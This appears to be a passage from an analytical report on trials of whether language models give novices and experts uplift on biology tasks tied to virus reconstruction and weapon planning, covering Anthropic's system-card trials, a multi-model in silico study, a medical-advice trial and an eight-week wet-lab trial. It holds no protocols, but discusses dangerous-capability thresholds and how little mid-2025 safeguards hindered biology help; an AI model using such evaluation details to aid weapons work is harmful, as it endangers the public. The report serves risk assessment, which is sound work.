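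The November 2025 results for Claude Opus 4.5 come from a narrower, more specialised task. People with PhD-level training wrote a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus. Graders scored it and counted up to 18 critical failures, any one of which would probably ruin the procedure. Anthropic used this task again for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

| Model and date | Participants | Internet only | With model | Ratio | Any plan free of fatal errors? |
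|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Outside recruits, group sizes not given | 24% | 50% | 2.1 | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Anthropic staff, group sizes not given | 27% | 57% | 2.1 | No |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Outside recruits described as novices, 8–10 per group | 25% | 63% | 2.53 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | PhD-level experts, 11 without the model and 10 with it | About 34% (inferred) | 67% | 1.97 | Not stated; average of 5.8 critical failures |
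| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | PhD-level biologists without weapons expertise, 6 without the model and 12 with it | Chart only | Chart only | Not given | No; the best had two |

Anthropic reported a 1.97-fold gain with Opus 4.5. The model users scored 0.668, which implies a control score of about 0.34 and a gain of about 33 points out of 100. GPT-4 had raised the accuracy of OpenAI's experts by about 10 points out of 100, although the tasks were different.

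The scores for Mythos Preview are harder to establish because Anthropic reported them only in a chart, and published readings of it disagree. One gives 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, among 33 participants. *Section 2*, an online summary of the same system card, gives the control score as 0.27. The chart also covers the Opus 4.5 trial, which had its own control group, so the two control scores may come from different groups. If the model users scored 0.64, their score was 1.7 times a control score of 0.37, or 2.4 times one of 0.27.

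The comparison between Mythos Preview and the internet involved only 18 people, 6 with only the internet and 12 with Mythos Preview. The figure of 33 participants is wrong, since it also counts 10 people with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5 runs in which Mythos Preview did the task by itself.

Those five runs of Mythos Preview alone scored at or above the median for people using the model. This suggests that even biologists with doctorates added little to what it could write without them. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing the model alone to allow this comparison.

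All these ratios compare average scores, not success rates. None of the 12 people using Mythos Preview produced a complete protocol. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 22%, by the same reasoning applied to the Llama 2 hackathon.

### How the control score changes the ratio

Suppose a model adds 30 points to people's scores in two trials. In the first, the internet-only group scores 20% and the model group 50%, a ratio of 2.5. In the second, the internet-only group scores 40% and the model group 70%, a ratio of 1.75. The lower ratio makes the model look much less useful in the second trial, even though it added the same number of points.

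The virus task, which Anthropic also ran with its older models, showed a similar pattern. Participants with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 1.32 times as high as the internet-only control group, compared with 1.82 times for Opus 4 and 1.97 times for Opus 4.5. These ratios imply control scores of about 31%, 27% and 34%, and gains of about 10, 22 and 33 percentage points. The gain in points grew nearly as much from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 as from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, although the ratio grew much less. Participants in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days instead of two, and Anthropic notes that the internet-only group scored higher than in the Opus 4 trial.

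A high control score also limits how large the ratio can get. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 5 or more on the weapon-planning task would mean significant additional risk, while 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. In the Opus 4 trial, the internet-only group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone with the model would have given a ratio of only 4, below the upper threshold.

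The result was close to the lower threshold, and a few people's scores could have determined whether it got there. If the internet-only group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have given a ratio of 2.8. In a group of ten, one person scoring 25 points lower would have reduced the average by that much.

### Changes in grading and conditions

Deloitte later updated its scoring guide, and the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the planning task fell from about 2.1 to 1.53. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4, a more capable model released at the same time. With the updated guide, the ratio was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Comparing Sonnet 4's ratio with the original 2.1 would wrongly suggest that it helped less than its predecessor. The updated ratios are the best evidence in the series that newer models gave novices more help with planning, although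 the Sonnet 4 group used an early version that was probably weaker than the one Anthropic released.

Ratios from different tasks are even less comparable. Opus 4's ratio was 2.53 for novices planning a weapon and 1.82 for PhD-level experts writing a virus protocol. Novices may have gained more from the model, or the planning task may have suited it better.

Results for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, show how much trial conditions can matter. Anthropic's February 2026 system card reports that people using the model on the virus task scored an average of 0.52, compared with 0.61 for Opus 4.5 and 0.50 for Opus 4. Anthropic had earlier reported a score of 0.668 for Opus 4.5. Users of Opus 4.6 also averaged 6.6 critical failures, compared with 5.6 for users of Opus 4.5.

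The Opus 4.6 group's lower score on the virus task is probably due mostly to chance or to having three days instead of the Opus 4.5 group's four, though Opus 4.6 may have been less helpful on this task. In a separate trial, 20 molecular biologists with PhDs designed novel biological workflows, some with a model and some with only the internet. The model users scored about twice as high, with no significant difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

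The number of critical failures is easier to compare over a longer period because it does not depend on a control group. On the virus task, the average fell from 9.6 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 8.4 with Opus 4 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Newer models seem to have helped people avoid or correct more errors, but the remaining errors were still enough to make the protocols fail.

### What Anthropic concluded about Opus 4

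Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. It requires these for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for Claude 3.7 Sonnet based on its tests, but could not do so for Opus 4 because it considered the ratio of 2.53 too close to 2.8.

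Being unable to rule out significant help is a weaker conclusion than finding it. The planning trial found that people wrote better plans with Opus 4, but it did not establish whether the true ratio was below 2.8 or whether a better plan would bring anyone much closer to a weapon.

This report's rough check of the ratio uses Anthropic's published scores of 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13%. Anthropic does not explain the ± figures. If they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 25 to 51 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the improvement. The corresponding interval for the ratio is about 1.7 to 3.7, so the true ratio could be above or below 2.8. For Sonnet 4, the same method gives an interval of about 1.1 to 2.6, which is consistent with Anthropic's decision to release that model without the stronger safeguards.

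Anthropic's other tests of Opus 4 gave mixed results. Deloitte's specialists saw substantially increased risk in parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers. Working without human users, the model scored 0.83 on one virology planning exercise, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign of dangerous ability, and 0.72 on another. It beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and well below the threshold of 27.

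Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) accordingly describes the safeguards for Opus 4 as a precaution. Anthropic went further in the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, writing that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This judgement about the later model does not change what the Opus 4 result showed.

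### Objections and replies

The groups were very small. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) calls the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trials "small" and says only that people with Claude "seemed to outperform" the others. Small groups are less of a problem when the gain is as large as it was with Opus 4, but they are a serious problem for comparing one model with the next, because those differences are smaller and a few unusually able participants can produce them. The descriptions of the planning trials also do not mention random assignment. Without it, the people given Claude might have been better planners to begin with.

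Claude 3.7 Sonnet may also have refused some participants' requests. The system card describes a model with its safeguards removed, but *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* says the outside recruits used two preview versions, only one of which Anthropic had designed to be less likely to refuse. The ratio may therefore understate what the model could do.

Anthropic was also testing its own product. It has a reason to prefer low scores, because high ones can oblige it to add costly safeguards, but it might also benefit from reporting some danger, because it presents itself as unusually careful. Deloitte did the grading, but this is only a partial check because Deloitte also designed the virus task and supplied the specialists who tested Opus 4. Anthropic can also point out that outside recruits and its own staff gained similar amounts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 26 and 30 points respectively.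 Researchers elsewhere have since found that novices do better on hard biology questions with mid-2025 models from several developers, including Opus 4.

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic said in advance that a ratio above 2, or an average below 4.5 critical failures, would be an important signal. The model missed the first threshold with a ratio of 1.97. Anthropic then lowered the second threshold from 4.5 to 1.8 failures, saying that this better reflected the difficulty of carrying out a complex protocol. Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, which would have met the original threshold but not the new one.

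This is less convenient than it looks. Anthropic announced the change with Opus 4.6, which at 6.6 failures would not have met either version, and had already warned that the original thresholds were highly conservative and might change. It applied strong safeguards to Mythos Preview anyway, so the change made little practical difference to that model.

Outsiders cannot check the tasks or the full scoring guides, because Anthropic withholds some thresholds and results as too sensitive. Secrecy is reasonable when a scoring guide might help someone build a weapon, but it means readers cannot tell whether the graders rewarded longer answers, a problem OpenAI noticed in its own study. Anthropic says it shares its complete assessment with outside testing partners, which helps but does not let independent researchers repeat the trials. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in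 the Claude Mythos 5.1*, most of Anthropic's later judgement about novel weapons depends on weaknesses that models showed in red teaming, so the secrecy affects some of its most important evidence.

Most other developers were publishing less. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI companies and lists such a trial only for Anthropic. It leaves out the trials that OpenAI and Meta reported in 2024, so it probably covers only models current in July 2025.

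Anthropic accepts that written plans are an imperfect substitute for real attempts, which also require materials, persistence and practical skill. In 2024 it ran a wet-lab pilot with eight people, some using Claude and some only the internet, and saw no sign that Claude helped. All eight did surprisingly well on the basic procedures, which left little room for a model to improve their results. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many people think, and co-sponsored a larger laboratory trial to test this.

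## Novices answering hard biology questions with mid-2025 models

Each of Anthropic's trials tested one developer's models, usually with about ten people in a group. In a later study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices could switch between models from several developers while they worked through about 210 difficult biology tasks. ("In silico" means on a computer.) They were right roughly three and a half times as often with models as with the internet alone. The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models and supplies data for training them.

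### Who answered, and with what help

Zhang and colleagues counted participants as novices if they reported little or no experience with complex biological experiments. This check was imperfect, since one participant's notes mention past wet lab work.

Ten of the 57 participants had mostly non-scientific backgrounds, such as degrees in English, film or psychology. Over two months, these ten answered six sets of written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. Comparing people with themselves reduces the effect of differences in ability. The other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program in Python. They did longer coding and design tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to a task and one condition.

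The model users had OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among others. They could also use Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, but only 11% of participants used it, so the study is weak evidence about that model.

People in the internet-only condition had to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries. The researchers could not rule out that someone consulted a chatbot elsewhere, but they thought it unlikely because most people answering the written questions were staff who worked in person for hourly pay and got no bonus for right answers.

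The same arrangement gave people little reason to persist with a question they could not answer. Time limits ran from 90 minutes to 13 hours, but participants could stop if they had made no real progress since their last half-hourly check. They also knew which condition they were in, and several wrote that a model would have helped. If people without a model gave up sooner, part of the measured gain comes from a difference in effort.

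### Scores by task set

Zhang and colleagues' main result is that novices with models gave 4.16 times as many right answers per wrong answer as novices without them (an odds ratio, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87). They estimate that accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a difference of about 12 percentage points and a risk ratio of about 3.5. Even the bottom of the interval is well above 1, so it is hard to doubt that the models helped somewhat on these tasks.

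The gain varied widely between tasks. A dash in the table marks a score that the paper shows only in a chart or omits.

| Task set | Kind of task | Internet only | With models | Experts with internet | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Laboratory troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
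| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Laboratory techniques | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | Papers, figures, databases and DNA sequences | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard short-answer questions | – | 27.8% | – | 21.1% (best), 10.7% (average) |
| Coding, first task | Handling DNA sequences | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |
| Coding, second task | A problem on which everyone failed | 0% | 0% | – | – |
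| Long-Form Virology | Design problem with the key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

Model users also did better on the three sets with no internet-only score in the table, on a third coding task involving laboratory robots, and on World Class Biology, a set of 20 research problems. The widest gap, on the first coding task, is based on only about 15 people.

In the first three sets, each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts as right only if it picks out every true one and no false ones. Someone guessing at random on four statements would succeed one time in 16. People who scored 5% may therefore still have found useful information on the web. But when Zhang and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, model users were still ahead at every checkpoint.

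Multiple-choice questions also avoid a problem in OpenAI's GPT-4 study, where longer written answers may have earned higher marks. Model users in this study wrote longer notes, but length did not count toward their scores.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, led development of the Virology Capabilities Test, which appeared in 2025. Several of the test's developers also worked on Zhang's study. According to the Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, virologists with doctorates wrote and checked the test's 322 questions, which cover how to solve practical laboratory problems and can include images.

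The virologists who took the test could use the web and any other resource except language models and colleagues. They averaged 22.1% on questions that, according to Time, were in their own areas of expertise. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. o3 beat 94% of the virologists on questions matched to each one's speciality.

The questions are meant to be "Google-proof", or hard to answer with a web search, so the test helps show whether models can provide information that people seldom write down clearly. The high scores are evidence that a model can supply some of what Sandbrink called weak tacit knowledge.

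It also means the test's makers chose questions on which an internet-only group would do badly. A novice's gain on such questions is weak evidence about the average problem in a biological project, since many of those problems might be solvable with a search engine. But people most need help with the problems they can't solve by searching, so the result is still worrying. The format makes the task easier in one respect, because people judge statements that a virologist has already written. In a laboratory, they would have to think of the possible explanations themselves.

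### Did novices really beat experts?

Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four task sets, and novices with models outscored the experts on three. Scale Labs, the company's research arm, wrote in its summary that a model can sometimes make up for years of biology study within hours.

Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 90 minutes on the Virology Capabilities Test and the two similar tests. The extra time did little for novices without models, whose scores hardly changed as they worked, but a virologist might use another hour better than a novice would. The researchers collected an answer from each novice every half hour, so they could compare novices and experts after about the same amount of time. An even fairer comparison would also give models to a group of experts.

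The leads over the experts are also small relative to the uncertainty. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 5.5 percentage points higher than the experts. The published counts suggest that novices with models gave at most 120 answers on that test, so their score has a standard error of at least 4 points and the lead could easily be luck. The 10-point lead on the pathogen test is more convincing but still borderline by the same calculation. The calculation ignores the uncertainty in the experts' own scores.

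The true uncertainty is greater, because the calculation treats every answer as independent. The ten participants without a science background gave nearly nine-tenths of all the answers. If two or three of them were unusually good with chatbots, they could noticeably raise the average scores with models. Some participants had worked in testing language models or writing prompts, which probably made them better at using them than the average novice.

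There is strong evidence that models helped these novices, fair evidence that the novices roughly matched the experts' scores on some tests, and weak evidence that they surpassed experts. Matching a score is also different from acquiring expertise. One model user wrote of a pathogen question that they had been finding answers more than learning the principles behind them.

### Finding a paper and interpreting it

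The long virology problem was the only task set on which model users did not score higher than the internet-only group. Both groups had up to two hours to study the same published paper, then worked through a six-part design problem based on its method. The internet-only group scored 58.2% and the model group 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Scale Labs writes that the largest gaps appeared on longer, more complex tasks, but this was the longest task.

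Zhang and colleagues think that supplying the paper changed the task from searching the literature to interpreting one source. When they tested models alone without the paper, the models consistently found suitable literature. If a model helps with such a problem mainly by finding the right source, giving everyone that source removes most of the advantage of using a model. RAND's best-scoring team had likewise done well mainly by reading academic papers closely.

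One internet-only participant was at first stuck on an unfamiliar file format, but made decent progress after reading the documentation. The participant thought a model would have saved time but was less necessary for this task than for tasks that require gathering a lot of information.

This result is limited evidence because only about 15 people attempted the problem, and no group attempted it without the paper. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for the last section. Model users did better on one of the six parts and worse on three, so the models may have helped with some kinds of interpretation and hindered others.

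The participants' training matters too. Those with a science or engineering background could probably follow the paper once they had it. Models do seem able to help this group, since people with the same background gained a lot on the first coding task. The ten participants without that training sometimes struggled to understand what they found. One of them, working without a model on a pathogen question, wrote that the available resources were far too complex and that a model could have simplified the terms.

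Finding a source and understanding it may therefore be separate obstacles. Readers who can follow a methods section may need a model mostly to find the right paper, while those who can't may get little from the paper without an explanation. Giving the key paper to half of each group, with and without models, would test this directly.

### What the participants' notes add

After each task, participants wrote about how they had worked. Model users most often said the most useful help was explaining concepts (35%), followed by finding information (25%). Only 12% said it was spotting errors.

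Zhang and colleagues had a language model classify the notes and came to a different view. They estimated that access to models raised the share of responses describing a major correction by 37 percentage points but made no clear difference to how often people did their own research. They suggest that the gain may come more from correcting errors than from explanations.

This is possible, but the interval runs from 6 to 67 points. Model users also wrote much longer notes, parts of which appear to be pasted from the models. Longer notes have more room for mentions of corrections, so the estimate may partly measure how thoroughly people described their work.

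The claim that 89.6% of model users had no difficulty with safeguards also comes from the notes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing safeguards hardly hinder misuse. Strictly, 89.6% is the share of model users whose notes did not mention such difficulty. The researchers asked when models had been unhelpful or frustrating, but not specifically about refusals, and some users may not have bothered to record them.

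The automated classification was not very reliable on this point either. It recorded "LLM refusal" for 25% of model users, but also for 22% of people in the internet-only condition, who had no model. The published percentages for model users are consistent with a total of 77 people, but only 57 took part in the whole study, so the analysis probably counted some people more than once.

Many of the questions concern ordinary laboratory work, which a model has little reason to refuse. On the long virology problem, two of the four models the researchers tested without novices refused most or all requests. The study shows that safeguards left plenty of useful biology help available, but it doesn't show that they barely work against dangerous requests.

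### Why a model alone can beat its user

Models working alone often outscored the people using them. On the molecular biology test, novices with models got 25.3%, while a model alone got 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 42.2% and 60.5%.

Part of this gap comes from the choice of model. These solo scores seem to be from the best model on each test, and a novice could not know beforehand which model that would be. On the pathogen test, where Zhang and colleagues report the models' average score, people matched that average almost exactly.

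Disagreement between models was a problem for the novices. About half said they were unsure which model's answer to trust, and one found that Claude and Gemini contradicted each other and had to search for the answer elsewhere. More than four-fifths tried to verify what the models told them, but someone who does not know the subject may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

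Novices were also bad at knowing when they were right. Models made people more accurate and more confident, but model users who said they were 100% confident were correct about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for equally confident people without models. In a real project, a confident mistake could waste weeks of work.

Humanity's Last Exam seems to be an exception, because people using models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. But the set had only 18 questions, so those scores amount to about five right answers and four. The researchers stopped using the set early because a few participants found questions from it posted in full online.

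### When the user has to describe the problem

A much larger trial in medicine shows how users can fail to obtain information that a model is able to provide. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the UK written descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and decide what kind of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, often the National Health Service's.

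When the models received the full description directly, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%.

The comparison group did no worse than the model users at choosing care and did better at naming conditions. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which would put its success rate somewhere between 40% and 50%. The trial therefore found negative uplift on naming conditions and no detectable uplift on choosing care, even though the models could give most of the answers.

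Bean and colleagues traced the loss to two stages. First, people left out information. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user began with only some of the relevant details, and in nine of those the user never added more. Across all conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, well below the models' scores without users.

Participants then often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so their choices were right only slightly more often than the models' suggestions.

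The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The models correctly told one to get emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

The researchers also replaced the human participants with a model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. Developers who use simulated novices to measure uplift may get similarly misleading results.

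Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, so newer models might ask better questions and give more consistent advice. The scenarios also favoured the comparison group because they covered common conditions, for which good public advice is easy to find.

The users' training may also matter. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 participants, medical students with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. On one case, a disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the model users were right and nobody in the control group was. Medical students have learned which symptoms matter, and the control group had much more room to improve on the unusual case. But Bean and colleagues cite earlier studies in which doctors and radiologists, despite their training,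 did worse with AI help than the AI did alone.

Zhang's novices had the advantage of questions that already contained the relevant details, often with a list of possible answers, and about 80% of the novices asked a model for the answer directly. Members of the public in the medical trial also had a complete description in front of them, but many put only some of it into their first message.

A model should have its greatest advantage over a manual when laboratory work goes wrong, but the user must notice what matters before telling the model about it. The question sets largely skip that step by describing the problem, so the large gains on them may not carry over to real laboratory work. *From Protocol to Pipette (2026)*, a commentary from the University of Virginia, raises the possibility that a novice could instead have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry out a design made with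 AI. Trained staff could notice and describe problems that the novice would miss, but they might also recognise a dangerous request.

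## The 2025 laboratory trial and its reanalysis

Zhang and colleagues measured large gains on tasks that people did at a computer. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether models also help novices do laboratory work. It gave 153 people eight weeks in a wet lab, about half with language models and half with the internet alone. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues report that 5.2% of the model users completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

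Some readers took this as confirmation that hands-on skill is the real barrier. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat logs, and their findings favour the second view for at least one of the tasks.

### Eight weeks without a teacher

Hong and colleagues recruited people around Boston who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological subject. Although new to laboratory work, they had some background in science, unlike the English and film graduates who answered many of Zhang's questions. They averaged about 115 on a test of non-verbal reasoning for which the general population's average is 100.

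An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The model users could choose among the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end of the trial. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen conversations, and the tasks were harmless, so refusals probably explain little of the result. Both groups first had four hours of training in how to use models.

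Firewalls blocked the internet-only group from using chatbots and seeing AI summaries in search results. Participants could read discussion forums but could not post in them or email anyone for advice. Four of the 76 later said they had occasionally used AI tools to help with the study, and excluding these four changed none of the conclusions.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring the amount of a genetic molecule. Cell culture, cloning and virus production made up the core series of tasks, which stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose unrelated, low-risk materials for the tasks so that nobody could combine the results into something dangerous.

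Participants received a goal for each task but no procedure, and nobody showed them how the equipment worked. They had to pick their materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions, of which they attended 37 on average. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

An attacker would face more obstacles than these volunteers, who did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or use the product of one task in the next.

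### Results by task

The counts in the table follow from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Risk ratio (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence (cell culture, cloning and virus production) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.759 |
| Measuring liquids | 59 of 76 (78%) | 63 of 77 (82%) | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.329 |
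| Cell culture | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 14 of 76 (18%) | 12 of 77 (16%) | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 9 of 76 (12%) | 14 of 77 (18%) | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.192 |
| Measuring a genetic molecule | 5 of 76 (7%) | 8 of 77 (10%) | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.290 |

The p-values come from one-sided tests, so they are high for the core sequence and cloning, where the model users did slightly worse.

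The cell culture task gives the best evidence of uplift. Model users succeeded at it more often than other participants, and the gap was wider among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, where 79.7% of model users succeeded against 62.5% of the others (p = 0.025). That difference would not be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for five tasks. Hong and colleagues did not apply one because each task tests a separate skill, but a correction is still relevant because readers have picked out cell culture partly for having the most striking result.

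Model users also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. Over roughly 53 days, they spent an average of 33.3 days without having succeeded, compared with 39.3 days for the group without models. People who never succeeded were counted as still trying at the end, so the six-day difference reflects a higher success rate as well as faster work.

The model users' lead in virus production may have started with the cell culture task, which people had to pass before they could try to make a virus. Among those who passed, 14 of 53 model users (26%) produced the virus, compared with 9 of 42 internet-only users (21%). Most of the lead disappears in this comparison, although the groups being compared are no longer randomly assigned.

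### Combining the tasks

Hong and colleagues combined the five results, each inconclusive on its own, in a Bayesian model. The model starts with mild assumptions about how large an effect is plausible and updates them with the data. It estimates that, for a typical task of this kind, people with language models succeed 1.42 times as often as people without them, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model's assumptions, there is an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1.

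The 1.42-fold estimate is probably the most useful one from the trial, though the researchers turned to it only after so few people had succeeded at the separate tasks. It applies to one task at a time, so someone who needs to complete three in a row could benefit more. If the tasks were independent, a 1.42-fold gain on each would multiply to nearly 2.9. But the model's estimate for the core sequence was only 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), probably because there was no gain in cloning.

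Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after liquid measurement into 22 stages and counted how many people reached each one. The share who reached a given stage was higher among model users at 21 of the 22 stages, all but the last stage of cloning. Because anyone who reaches the fourth stage of a task has also passed the first three, the evidence is closer to four comparisons, one per task, than to 22 separate ones. For these four, the estimated probability that models helped ranges from 81% to 96%.

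In cloning, 22 model users and 18 internet-only users met the trial's halfway standard, which required one of two products and tolerated small faults. Finishing required both products without faults, which 12 model users and 14 internet-only users achieved. So a little over half of the model users who got halfway finished, compared with more than three-quarters of the internet-only users. The numbers are too small to establish that models made people worse at finishing, but they are evidence against the idea that a model's main value in the laboratory is helping people correct the last few errors.

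### Why the trial could miss a doubling

The planners had expected much higher success rates. Their simulations assumed that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the model users would complete the core sequence, and the trial was large enough under those assumptions.

| Task | Planners' assumption, internet only | Planners' assumption, with models | Observed, internet only | Observed, with models |
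|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |

The planners accurately predicted how many internet-only participants would manage cell culture, but their predictions for the other two tasks were far off. They also expected models to help most with cloning, where the trial showed no benefit.

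Because so few participants succeeded, even a large relative change would involve only a few people. Doubling the odds of completing the core sequence would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, or from about five people to nine or ten. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Four model users finished, compared with five people in the internet-only group. Given those five, at least 13 model users, or about 2.6 times the internet-only rate, would have had to finish for the result to be significant.

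The trial was better at ruling out very large effects. Its 95% interval for the core sequence runs from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9, so the data are clearly inconsistent with the 21.6-point gain the planners expected and hard to reconcile with a threefold increase in the success rate. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly concludes that the result gives some confidence that there was no large effect.

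That confidence applies to novices like these, working for eight weeks with mid-2025 models. If one person in 15 succeeds unaided, most people would still fail in that time even if models made success several times more likely. People with more time might do better, but the trial cannot show whether models would help them more or less.

Forecasters were also too optimistic. In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the model users to finish. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, they would associate it with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently expected much of a gain in the laboratory to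 be lost before it led to an attack.

After the forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved closer together. It is hard to know how much the results contributed to this, since people often move towards a group's opinion once they see it.

### YouTube, practice and the models

In the exit surveys, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. It ranked above every language model, although model users had spent more time with models than with any single website. The ranking may slightly understate how useful the models were, because people who found them helpful may have split their votes among ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Even so, videos can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample free of contamination, which are hard to learn from text, and the internet-only group had access to the same videos.

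As the weeks passed, participants without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that the models were helping. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the disappointment among those with models was probably with the models rather than the difficulty of the work.

The model users sent an average of 23 prompts a day. About 60% uploaded images, which is one way to get help with a mistake in the lab. Those who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, and those who used models more overall were not clearly more likely to succeed either. Hong and colleagues treat this as evidence against a simple link between using a model more and doing better. The evidence is weak because the estimate for overall use is compatible with anything from a modest drawback to a large advantage. People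 who are struggling may also ask more questions, which would hide a real benefit.

Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on the reasoning test had 1.9 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture, similar to the difference associated with having access to models (about 1.8 times the odds). RAND's planning exercise had also found large differences between teams with identical tools. An estimate of what an old model adds is therefore a poor guide to what an unusually capable user could do with it.

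The best evidence that models helped people correct errors comes from repeated attempts. The median number of attempts before success at cell culture was three with models and four without. For measuring liquids, it was five with models and eight without. The difference in measuring liquids is surprising because that skill depends on muscle memory, but the task also required some planning, and a model may have helped with the planning. Average completion times for the same task did not clearly differ, so the result needs repeating.

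### Wrong materials or unskilled hands

In the cloning task, before starting any lab work, participants had to work out from genetic sequences which materials to use and then choose a suitable method for assembling them. All of this can be done on a computer, so a capable model should have been most useful here. Hong and colleagues already noted that the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Model users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet-only group, but took about as long to submit correct ones.

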